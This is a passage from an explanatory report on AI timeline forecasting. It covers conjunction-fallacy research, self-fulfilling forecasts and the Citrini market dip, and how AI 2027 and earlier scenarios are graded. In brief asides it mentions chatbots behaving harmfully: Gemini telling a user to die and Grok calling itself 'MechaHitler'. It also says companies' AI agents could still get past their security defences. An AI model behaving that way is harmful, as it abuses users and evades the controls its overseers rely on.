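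The same forecasters gave a 30% drop in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance, and a 0.36% chance when the scenario also included a dramatic rise in oil prices. In a separate experiment with 245 students, the estimates were 2.2% for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America and 3.1% for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

According to the forum post *Conjunction Fallacy*, the Istanbul result can't be explained by people reading the simpler statement too narrowly, as "suspension but no invasion", because each group saw only one statement. That explanation is a common objection to experiments of this kind.

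A better objection is that the second group learned of a possibility the first group may not have considered, an invasion of Poland. Anyone who thinks of a new way for an event to happen should consider the event more likely. On this view, the forecasters lacked imagination, but none of them broke a rule of probability. The effect was smaller for the oil question, which fits this explanation because a large fall in consumption already suggests a rise in prices. If the objection is right, a scenario can improve a forecast, but the reader should then raise their estimate that the outcome will happen by any route, and keep it above their estimate for the particular story.

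### Why causes are so persuasive

In other experiments, people made the error with both statements in front of them. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a health survey of men in British Columbia and asked whether it was more probable that a randomly chosen participant had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of these students, 58% chose the second. When the question was instead about one man having had a heart attack and another, unrelated man being over 55, only 29% of a new group made the corresponding error. The two facts were as common as before, but age no longer helped to explain the heart attack. Scenario writers choose details that explain each other, so their stories are the kind most likely to mislead.

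How often people make this error depends on the task and on who they are. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages in the health survey, 65% of students without statistical training gave the combined event the higher percentage, compared with 28% of advanced students who had taken a statistics course. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so these rates don't show how common the error is in ordinary forecasting.

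Evidence is mixed on whether paying people reduces this error. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's gambles, 65% of students chose the worse bet when they played for real money and 62% when the choice was hypothetical. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin (2010) repeated the best-known problem, which asks whether a woman called Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. People made fewer errors when offered modest payments, and far fewer when they could consult each other. Professional forecasters often have both a financial incentive and people to consult, but an investor reading a viral scenario alone may have only the incentive.

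### Naming the cases and imagining the outcome

Listing the ways an event could happen can raise its judged probability even when the event stays exactly the same. "Death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "death due to an accident", but people tend to think it more likely. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explain this in *Support Theory* (1994). They assume that people weigh the evidence for descriptions of events, and that the judged probability of A rather than B is

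s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support that a description brings to mind. Naming several cases usually brings to mind more support than one general phrase does. In an invented example, a reader gives equal support, 1 each, to "AI causes a disaster by 2035" and "it doesn't", and so estimates 50%. If an author lists cyberattacks, engineered diseases and any other cause, the support for disaster might rise to 1.5 and the estimate to 60%. An author who instead listed the ways that people could prevent a disaster might lower it to 40%.

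The formula implies that a person's estimates for an event and its opposite always sum to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found sums both above and below 100%, so the theory needs at least some revision. The effect of listing cases remains, but its size is harder to predict.

Just imagining an outcome may make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll had some people imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others that Gerald Ford had. He reported in 1978 that people were more inclined to expect the victory they had imagined.

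Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) comes closest to testing how AI scenarios affect experts' forecasts. He asked specialists for the probabilities of several possible futures on questions such as whether Quebec would leave Canada, and had them work through scenarios leading to each. Exactly one of these futures had to happen, so the probabilities should have summed to one, but after the exercise they summed to more. The more open-minded experts, who were generally the better forecasters, inflated their estimates the most, apparently because they could find something plausible in every story.

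### The year in the title of AI 2027

*AI 2027* was named for the year its authors thought most likely for the arrival of a superhuman coder, though their median estimates were later. *Comments on "AI 2027"* argued that, by the authors' own beliefs, events would probably discredit their warning just before people needed it. If a superhuman coder arrived in 2029, the public would have spent 2028 hearing that the forecasters had been wrong. The critic accepted that precise stories attract discussion and make testable predictions, but saw no reason to offer only one when the forecasters didn't think it especially likely.

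One of the scenario's authors replied that each of them gave at least a 20% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and that Kokotajlo gave nearly 50%. This author also mentioned the many caveats in the text, but sympathised with the worry about credibility and thought that perhaps the team should have set the story later. Another commenter defended the format, saying that readers can reuse the parts of a precise story when they think about other futures.

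By the team's own estimates, there was between a 50% and 80% chance that 2027 would end without a superhuman coder. How much that outcome would damage the team's reputation depends on what readers think it predicted. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that the team's forecasts are equally likely to be good or worthless, and that if they are worthless, there is a 90% chance of no superhuman coder by the end of 2027. If the reader knows that the team gave this a 60% chance, reaching the end of 2027 without one lowers the reader's confidence in the team from 50% to 40%. For a reader who took the title to mean that the team was 90% sure of a superhuman coder by then, confidence would fall to 10%.

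To prevent misunderstandings, the team added a note to the scenario's website in November 2025 explaining that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, and that the title gave their most likely year, not their medians. The confusion continued in 2026. Sarma and colleagues describe Kokotajlo as moving from about 2027 to about 2030, which compares the title year with a later median, as the newspapers did that January. This hardly affects their argument, because they consider the difference between 2027 and 2030 unimportant for planning. But if people reviewing the field for policymakers can make this mistake, casual readers will too.

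### Forecasts that alter their own outcome

A convincing forecast can also change what happens, which Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. Optimistic forecasts about AI attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Their main example is Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about how fast computer chips were improving. The American semiconductor industry then built its technology road maps around it, and companies invested to keep up because they expected their rivals to do the same.

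Sarma and colleagues suggest that agreeing on AI timelines could help people coordinate safety research and prepare regulation. But forecasters and AI companies belong to some of the same social networks, so they may share errors and reinforce them.

Forecasts are harder to score when publishing them changes the outcome. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance if nobody forecasts it, and governments respond to warnings by taking precautions. If publishing a probability of p changes the true chance to 40% − 0.3p, then publishing 40% reduces it to 28%, and the forecast is too high because governments acted on it. Only a forecast of about 31% remains correct after publication.

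An optimistic forecast of a technical milestone can make the milestone more likely by influencing investors. If their response makes the true chance 10% + 0.8p, where p is the published forecast, then publishing 30% produces a true chance of 34%, and publishing 70% produces 66%. Two forecasters who published these figures would both look well calibrated, and it would be hard to tell from their records which of them understood the technology.

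*AI 2027* could lead governments to slow the race it describes, or to decide that they have to win it. If the race slows, the authors could claim that their warning worked, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether it had or whether the forecast was simply wrong. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how timelines change under different policies. A forecast that assumes no new controls on AI isn't proved wrong if governments introduce some.

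### The Citrini sell-off

In February 2026 a scenario seemed to move the stock market within a day. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on a Sunday, written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI agents, the workers spend less, and company revenues fall, so companies replace more workers. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 38% from its peak. Citrini labelled the piece a scenario, not a prediction.

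On the Monday, the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones 1.7%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Shares in Visa, Mastercard and several other companies named in the memo also fell. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

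Investors were also worried about new American tariffs, and the AI company Anthropic had just released a tool for COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. Shares of IBM, which sells related systems, fell 13.2% after that announcement.

Even if the memo caused the whole 1% fall, that doesn't mean investors believed it. A rise of about 2.6 percentage points in the chance of a 38% crash would be enough to explain the fall, since 0.026 × 38% is about 1%. Some investors may have noticed a real risk for the first time, as the second group in Istanbul may have done, and others may have reacted to a vivid story, but we can't tell from the price change how much each contributed.

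The critics questioned the links between the steps. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal doubted whether the story was internally consistent. Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026) describes a reply from the trading firm Citadel Securities, which argued that the spiral requires wages to collapse while the owners of capital spend none of their gains. The firm added that rapid automation would raise the price of computing power, and that companies would keep their human workers wherever they became cheaper than AI. If either argument is right, one of the story's conditional probabilities is much lower than it seems, and the plausibility of the other steps can't make up for it.

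### Remedies

Offering several scenarios keeps readers from fixing on a single future, but Tetlock's experiment suggests that each story may inflate the probability readers give to the future it describes. Suppose a reader gives three futures probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, then raises them to 60%, 50% and 40% after reading a story about each. Dividing by the total of 150% makes them sum to 100% again, but they are now 40%, 33% and 27%. The most likely future has dropped from 50% to 40% only because the others became easier to imagine. The choice of scenarios also matters. Both endings of *AI 2027* come after a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, so comparing them doesn't show how uncertain that date is.

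Authors can also attach a probability to a broad claim, such as a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and to each ending if that claim comes true. A probability for the exact story would be useless. They also need to reserve some probability for futures they haven't written. If *AI 2027* had printed "20% to 50% by the end of 2027" beside its title, much of the dispute over the year might not have arisen.

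A third option is for readers to write down their own probabilities before they read the story. The nearest evidence comes from the health survey, where small changes to the questions greatly reduced the share of students who gave the combined event a higher figure than heart attacks alone:

| How the students answered | Share making the error |
|---|---|
| In percentages | 65% |
| In percentages, estimating the share of men over 55 before the combined event | 31% |
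| In numbers of men out of 100 | 25% |
| In numbers of men, estimating how many were over 55 before the combined event | 11% |

A reader of an AI scenario could similarly imagine 100 possible futures and estimate how many include the outcome and how many reach it by the route in the story. This may work less well than it did in the survey, because people can't count imagined futures as they can count men. Tversky and Kahneman also found that explaining the rule and offering bets did little to correct people's answers about Linda.

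Writing down an estimate before reading the detailed story at least exposes any contradiction. If a forecaster in Istanbul had put 0.14% on a break in relations before reading about Poland, and then 0.47% on the invasion and the break together, they would have seen that one of the figures had to change, but would still have had to work out which.

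## How scenarios are graded after the fact

No long scenario comes true in every detail, so the AI Futures Project grades a scenario by how quickly its events are happening. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) explain this method in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and apply it to the first nine months of their own scenario.

### From a story to a speed

A forecaster writes a detailed scenario and later checks whether events have roughly followed it or gone in a different direction altogether. If they have followed it, the forecaster estimates how fast events are moving and shifts the rest of the forecast earlier or later to match.

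The estimate of speed is a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. For a single quantity,

pace = months the story took to reach today's level / months that have really passed

Suppose a company's revenue doubles every four months in a scenario. After eight real months, it has doubled only once. The scenario reached that level in month four, so the pace is 4/8, or 0.5. The pace is a ratio of times, not amounts. If revenue had doubled four times in the scenario's first eight months and only twice in reality, it would be a quarter of the predicted amount, but the pace would still be 0.5.

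The forecaster rescales the story by dividing the time to each later event by the pace. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and its "takeoff", from fully automated coding to superintelligence, runs through 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65, that becomes 32 to 51 months, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allow for slower growth in computing power and research staff, and get mid-2028 to mid-2030.

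Rescaling every date by one number assumes that all parts of the scenario slow down equally. But the takeoff in *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research, and if that speed-up is further behind schedule than everything else, the takeoff could come later than the average pace implies. The two authors also don't simply adopt the rescaled dates. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

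### The February 2026 grading

The two authors put the overall pace at about 65%. The main results behind that figure, for the period to the end of 2025, were:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% | Far behind |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
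| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Behind |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Depends on which curve counts | METR's measurements | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| AI's effect on the speed of AI research | Rising through 2025 | About where the authors had thought it stood at the start | Far behind |
| Computing power | Several predictions | Mostly as predicted, except perhaps the largest training run | Mostly on pace |

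SWE-bench was the clearest miss, with scores rising 2.5 points instead of the expected 13. If the scenario's predicted score rises in a straight line, actual progress was about 0.19 times as fast as predicted.

The two figures for the time horizon compare the same measurements with different curves. Progress was slightly faster than on a central curve from the April 2025 timelines model, chosen from those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. But it was only 0.66 times as fast as on the steeper curve in the graph the team originally shared, which contained an error. The corrected curve is a sensible way to test the model, though the steeper one is a fairer test of how well the published forecast did.

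The result for AI's effect on research is also hard to interpret, because nobody can observe this effect directly. After publishing the scenario, its authors decided that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had thought. In an invented example, a scenario has a quantity rising steadily from 20 to 30 in ten months, but it actually rises from 12 to 22. It grows exactly as fast as predicted, but the scenario had it reaching 22 in month two, so the measured pace is 0.2. The project's actual figure for this category was about 17%, which means the world was further from automated research than the scenario had assumed. As Kokotajlo has pointed out, it doesn't mean AI's usefulness grew at 17% of the expected speed.

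### How weighting changes the verdict

Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so a simple average depends heavily on that one subject. The 15 predictions have a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category and then across categories, they got between 58% and 66%.

Weighting alone could produce a gap of this size. If the seven computing predictions were exactly on pace and the other eight averaged 0.53, the mean of all 15 would be 0.75. If the same predictions were grouped into five categories, with computing power as one and each of the others averaging 0.53, the mean of the category averages would be 0.62.

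The choice makes a large difference to the rescaled scenario. At 58%, the takeoff would run from about April 2028 to January 2030. At 84%, it would run from about May 2027 to July 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the category averages because they are mainly unsure how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, not how much computing power companies will have. That is a good reason to use the averages, even though they produce the figure less favorable to the scenario.

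A pace below 1 also doesn't show that the authors were overconfident. Lifland wrote in a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027* that *AI 2027* had been roughly his 80th percentile for speed, and Astral Codex Ten described the scenario similarly when it came out. In the scenario, AI passes the human level in mid-2027, about 27 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028, about 39 months away, which implies a pace of around 0.7. Lifland's was 2031, which implies less than 0.4. If the pace stays constant, progress at 65% of the scenario's speed is therefore close to what Kokotajlo expected and much faster than Lifland expected.

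### The sentences without numbers

Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of the story's qualitative claims about 2025 to be on pace. The scenario predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants but few people would use them, and that specialised coding agents would begin to change programmers' work. Both predictions held up well. The scenario also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put the actual lead at zero to two months.

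Other verdicts depended on interpretation. The scenario predicted that AI models in normal use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically and Google's Gemini told a user to die. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors left the verdict open because a footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, and this incident was only partly provoked.

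Some of the scenario's predictions could hardly have failed. It described companies training a model to follow a written specification, which its authors admit was already happening when they published. It also said that companies would update their models "frequently". One reader took this to mean retraining every day or week and gave the prediction a B at best. Kokotajlo replied that continuous learning doesn't begin until early 2027 in the scenario, so readers shouldn't assume it in the predictions for 2025. His reply is consistent with the text, but "frequently" could mean every day or every few months, which makes the prediction easy to fulfil.

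### The August revision

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead raised the range to roughly 70–90%. Kokotajlo used about 75%. At that speed, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, compared with early 2028 at 60%. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo gave the method little weight and moved his own forecast one month earlier because of it. The AI Futures Project had published no newer grading by early October.

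The increase from 65% reflects changes in what the team graded as well as faster progress. The team dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including the missed SWE-bench prediction and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also began to estimate AI's effect on research separately for public models and for models that companies use internally. The two headline figures don't show how much the figure would have risen if the list of predictions had stayed the same.

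By then the largest numerical error was in the forecast of public concern about AI, which had barely changed in the poll the scenario used. The team wondered whether it had picked the wrong poll, since AI seemed to them far more prominent than a year earlier. A commenter objected that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it, and one of the authors agreed that readers should trust the chosen measure over the team's impressions. The authors had a better argument for leaving the poll out of the pace calculation: public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. But dropping the category after seeing its result would raise the average, so they should have made that argument before publication.

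The verbal claims in the early-2026 chapter on automated coding did well, but those in the mid-2026 chapter did badly. In that chapter, China's government has merged its AI companies' research and made computing power a priority. The team had seen no sign of this. It also doubted that American companies were as secure as the story described, because the companies' own AI agents could still get past their defences.

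### What outsiders found in AI 2027

An AI consultant in Hamburg has followed 53 predictions from the scenario. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) gives their status in April 2026:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker's headline result is that 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, are confirmed, ahead or on track. Counting only confirmed predictions gives 26%, while leaving out the 22 that are emerging or untestable gives 27 out of 31, or 87%. All three percentages are correct, so supporters and critics of the scenario can each choose the one that suits their case.

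The tracker's author found that the predicted events involving AI capabilities were mostly late, while those involving security and government were often early. For example, the scenario has an AI becoming a dangerous hacker in early 2027, but Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software flaws without being trained specifically to do so. The author uses AI agents to collect the evidence but approves each change of status, and says that one aim of the tracker is to create a sense of urgency.

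FutureSearch's forecasters, who had expected slower progress than the scenario's writers, also looked back after a year. Their *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares passages from the scenario with news events. It gives no score because its author couldn't measure how many of the story's details were right or how close they came. In the scenario, a company sidelines or fires "AI safety sympathizers" in May 2027. In February 2026, the American defence secretary declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow some military uses of its models, and a federal judge later blocked the order. FutureSearch treats these as similar because in both cases people in power regarded concern about safety as disloyalty.

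The scenario didn't predict a dispute between the government and a leading company over safety limits, and OpenAI's friendlier dealings with the Pentagon fit the story better. A reader who looks for resemblances in a long text will find some. FutureSearch didn't count the passages that had no counterpart in real events, though it noted that China had been less prominent than in the story. The comparison's author called it scary, but FutureSearch moved its median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder by only a year, from 2032 to 2031.

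### Scenarios with a longer record

*What 2026 looks like*, which Kokotajlo published in August 2021, has had more time to fail. For *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reviewer picked out 35 predictions about the years 2022 to 2024 and graded each:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
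| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

(The review's own bottom line has eight partly right and six wrong, which is an adding error.)

Kokotajlo correctly predicted several things that few people expected in 2021, such as that AI companies' revenue in 2023 would be high enough to recover training costs within about a year. The reviewer found his technical predictions more accurate than his social ones, and thought he had, if anything, underestimated AI's abilities. Kokotajlo wrongly predicted that many new chip factories would end the chip shortage by 2024.

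The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Some predictions were as vague as "the hype is building". When the reviewer had a language model grade the predictions for 2022 and 2023, its scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model couldn't search the web, which explains part of the difference. The reviewer also changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who had by then worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, so the review wasn't fully independent.

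Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo, its author. Kokotajlo had predicted that AI models would use notes to themselves and work in "bureaucracies" of several agents, which is close to what companies later built. He thinks getting the years right was partly luck. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and says the real figure is already in the billions.

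Kokotajlo's worst mistake concerned propaganda. He predicted that AI-driven persuasion and censorship would split the internet into separate networks for liberals, conservatives and other groups. He told Collier that he had basically missed on this, but that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, because the people who run bot networks don't publish their results. He also said his claims about chip factories had been too imprecise to show how wrong he was, so some of the scenario's claims still can't be graded five years later.

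Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar attempt in June 2024 with *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay in which he predicted AGI by 2027 and a race between the United States and China. Jamie Harris had the AI model Claude check the essay's main claims against evidence from March 2026 and published the results as *How did Leopold do?* (2026). Investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of Aschenbrenner's predictions, and benchmark scores were about in line with them. Revenue was at most $60 billion a year, below the $100 billion he had predicted by mid-2026. He also did not foresee that Chinese companies would innovate independently or that freely downloadable models would do so well.

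Readers changed this grading too. Harris softened the wording on revenue after one reader said that missing by less than a factor of two, with a few months still to go, wasn't a bad result. Another complained that the review had neglected the essay's central claim. This reader saw no arms race, since Chinese laboratories mostly copied American models and hadn't yet produced a competitive chip. The review later gained a section on China, and it concludes that competition had intensified as Aschenbrenner predicted. The disagreement was more about how much rivalry counts as a race than about the facts.

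A third reader, who keeps a running scorecard for the essay, rates three predictions as on track, one as wrong (that open models would fade) and two as undecided, including AGI by 2027. The three on track concern AI's abilities, progress in computing power and algorithms, and spending. None of them tests whether these trends lead to AGI by 2027, which is why people argue about the essay.

### One-year lists and an older futurist

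The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, publishes about ten predictions each year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partly right predictions get half credit. The most recent list did worst on full hits, with two out of ten.

Each prediction has a one-year deadline, so one that comes true late counts as a miss. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. This was wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Under the AI Futures Project's method, which uses a pace multiplier, the same prediction would get partial credit for happening at about a quarter of the expected speed. This method suits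 steady trends, where being late is different from being wrong. It is too lenient for one-off events, because any event that hasn't happened yet might only be late.

Grading a prediction takes judgement even when the prediction has a deadline. One prediction was that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. The State of AI Report counts this as correct because the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first on a web development leaderboard, though the report notes that Kimi K3 wasn't the best model overall. Another prediction, that local opposition to data centres would sway some American elections in 2026, received half credit before the November elections had taken place.

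The State of AI Report's predictions scored 57%, and those in Kokotajlo's essay would score 67% by the same rule. These scores don't show who forecasts better, because the two sets of predictions cover different questions and aren't equally hard. The State of AI Report says it prefers to predict unlikely events, since someone who predicted that nothing unusual would happen could score well without telling readers anything useful.

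*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* scores predictions for difficulty as well as correctness, using a system that the research group Arb developed to judge well-known futurists. Each prediction gets 0 to 2 points for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty, where 1 means that people already knew it and 5 means that no trend pointed to it. Multiplying the two gives a score out of 10. Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 for correctness and 3.37 overall, while Arb had given the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov 0.82 and 2.50. However, Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead and Kokotajlo at most a little over three, which could account for the entire difference in their scores.

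The system also rewards risky predictions. If a prediction of difficulty 5 is equally likely to be right or simply wrong, its expected score is 5, whereas a prediction that experts already agreed on gets only 4 even if it is certain to come true.

### How much a good grade proves

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, which gives them a reason to be lenient. They published their numerical predictions and results in a spreadsheet, and their first overall figure was unflattering, so there is no sign that they hid a bad result. The bigger risk is leniency in the many small decisions about which curve to use, which claims to leave out and whether a vague sentence came true. Outside graders reduce this risk, but not all of them are fully independent. The Hamburg tracker uses the AI Futures Project's grading as one of its reference points, so its agreement with that grading is weak confirmation.

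People also tend to review the scenarios that came true, because those are the ones they remember. If 50 people each write a scenario that has a 5% chance of looking impressive after five years through luck alone, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. With ten writers, the chance is 40%. Kokotajlo says such detailed scenarios are rare, which makes luck a less convincing explanation of his record. But he also told Collier that he knew several people at OpenAI and Anthropic who had expected AGI by now. He considers them a small minority compared with those who dismissed it, and nobody has systematically graded either group.

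The early chapters of a scenario are usually the easiest to get right. In the review of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, the share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% in the first full year to 44% in the third. So far, *AI 2027* has been tested mainly on years for which its forecasts largely match the expectations of sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor. Lifland and Kokotajlo think it will be hard, even at the end of 2026, to be highly confident about whether a takeoff will begin in 2027.

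Kokotajlo told Collier that his earlier record should be given some weight, "but not infinite either". He thinks people should generally expect *AI 2027* to be harder to get right than his 2021 essay, because it covers more technological change, though over fewer years. The essay covered the steps from programs that predict text to chatbots and then to agents. The newer scenario adds new kinds of AI models, large organisations of AI agents and an intelligence explosion.

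Grading of this kind can't measure calibration, because the authors didn't give a probability for each claim. Getting 19 of 35 predictions right is about what someone who gave each a 55% chance would expect, while someone who gave each a 90% chance would expect 31 or 32. Kokotajlo said in 2021 that he expected reality to diverge quickly from his story, which suggests that his confidence was closer to 55%, but he didn't give a probability that could be scored. Authors could solve much of this by publishing probabilities for the dozen claims that matter most and naming an outsider to judge them.

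## How to compare the three sources and combine them

Readers can compare dates from surveys, platforms and scenario writers only if they know what each date refers to and what it assumes. The newest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave forecasts for two systems more advanced than an automated coder. A "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly AI that a company would choose to use alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" could automate all white-collar work.

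| Source | Milestone | Condition | When asked | Who answered | Date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | HLMI: machines could do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues without major disruption | December 2024 | Part of a sample of 1,580 AI researchers | 2042 | Median of the averaged curve |
| AI Impacts | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | None stated | December 2024 | Another part of the sample | 2098 | Median of the averaged curve |
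| LEAP | AGI: on sale at a limited price, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in all non-physical occupations, and most of the panel agrees | It happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 | AI experts | 2050 | Median of individual forecasts |
| LEAP | The same | The same | April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | 2047 | Median of individual forecasts |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI": four tests | None | July 2026 | Site members | August 2028 | Median of the pooled forecast |
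| Metaculus | "First general AI system": four harder tests, one with a robot | None | July 2026 | Site members | October 2032 | Median of the pooled forecast |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Unclear at the time | April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | Median |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | Six authors | 2027 | "Likely", according to all six |
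| AI Futures Project | Top-expert-dominating AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | Six authors | Before 2028 | Probabilities from 35% to 65% |

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was a mode, and none of these figures is, so it isn't comparable with LEAP's 2050. A forecast of "likely" doesn't give a median either, but anyone who puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 above 50% must have a median no later than that. According to the newsletter writer Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland said his own median had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

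The AI Futures dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had never made clear whether their forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Their documentation implied that the forecasts did, but some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite.

Suppose an author thinks there is a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2027 if nobody slows AI down, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% = 42%, so the author can call the milestone likely without a slowdown and still expect it not to happen by that date. The November post calls for an industry-wide pause, so it clearly treats a slowdown as possible.

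### Converting a conditional date

LEAP's 2050 depends on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. If F(t) is the chance of arrival by year t, assuming that AGI does arrive before 2100, then the overall chance reaches 50% when

0.8 × F(t) = 0.5, so F(t) = 0.625

The experts' conditional curve passes through 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. On a straight line between those points, it reaches 62.5% in

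2050 + 15 × (62.5 − 50) / (75 − 50) = 2057.5

The unconditional date is therefore about 2057 or 2058. A curve that flattens gradually gives almost the same answer, about 2057.

The bigger uncertainty comes from combining the medians of separate questions, because the expert with the median probability of AGI is probably not the one with the median date. For example, three hypothetical experts might give AGI a 50%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50%, 30% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 25%, 24% and 86%, with a median of 25%. An exact conversion would multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

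### How much the definitions explain

The dates in the table run from 2027 to 2098. Differences in definitions and wording could explain most of that range, because the two AI Impacts dates are 56 years apart even though they come from the same survey and describe nearly the same achievement.

One person's date can also move by a decade when the definition changes. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He gives a 50% chance that AI would then take less than ten years to actually do half of those jobs. His date is therefore 2034 for the capability and somewhere in the 2040s for widespread use.

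If definitions explained everything, people who answered the same written question would agree. LEAP's panelists don't. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. Written as variances,

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central estimates

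If the variance between experts' central forecasts equals the variance within a typical expert's own forecast, the combined forecast has a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large as a typical expert's. Someone who consults only one expert will therefore tend to see too narrow a range, even if that expert is honest about being unsure.

Comparing Alexander's forecast with LEAP's gives a rough idea of how much the definitions of AGI matter. The LEAP experts give an overall chance of about 20% that AGI arrives by 2039. Alexander gives 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, which implies about 61% by 2039 if the probability rises steadily between those dates. LEAP's definition is harder to meet, however. If meeting it takes five years longer, Alexander's equivalent figure for 2039 falls to 50%, and if it takes ten, to about 32%. The difference in definitions would then explain about 25% to 70% of the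 41-point gap.

Delays from price, release and recognition explain less of the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. Even the most cautious of the project's six authors gives a 35% chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028. If those delays added ten years, the forecast would still be 35% before 2038, compared with the LEAP experts' 20% by 2039.

Some of that gap comes from newer evidence. AI Futures revised its dates mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. LEAP's panelists had answered six months earlier. But people also interpret the same evidence differently. Zvi, responding to the same METR report, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation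 with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Forecasts inside a scenario

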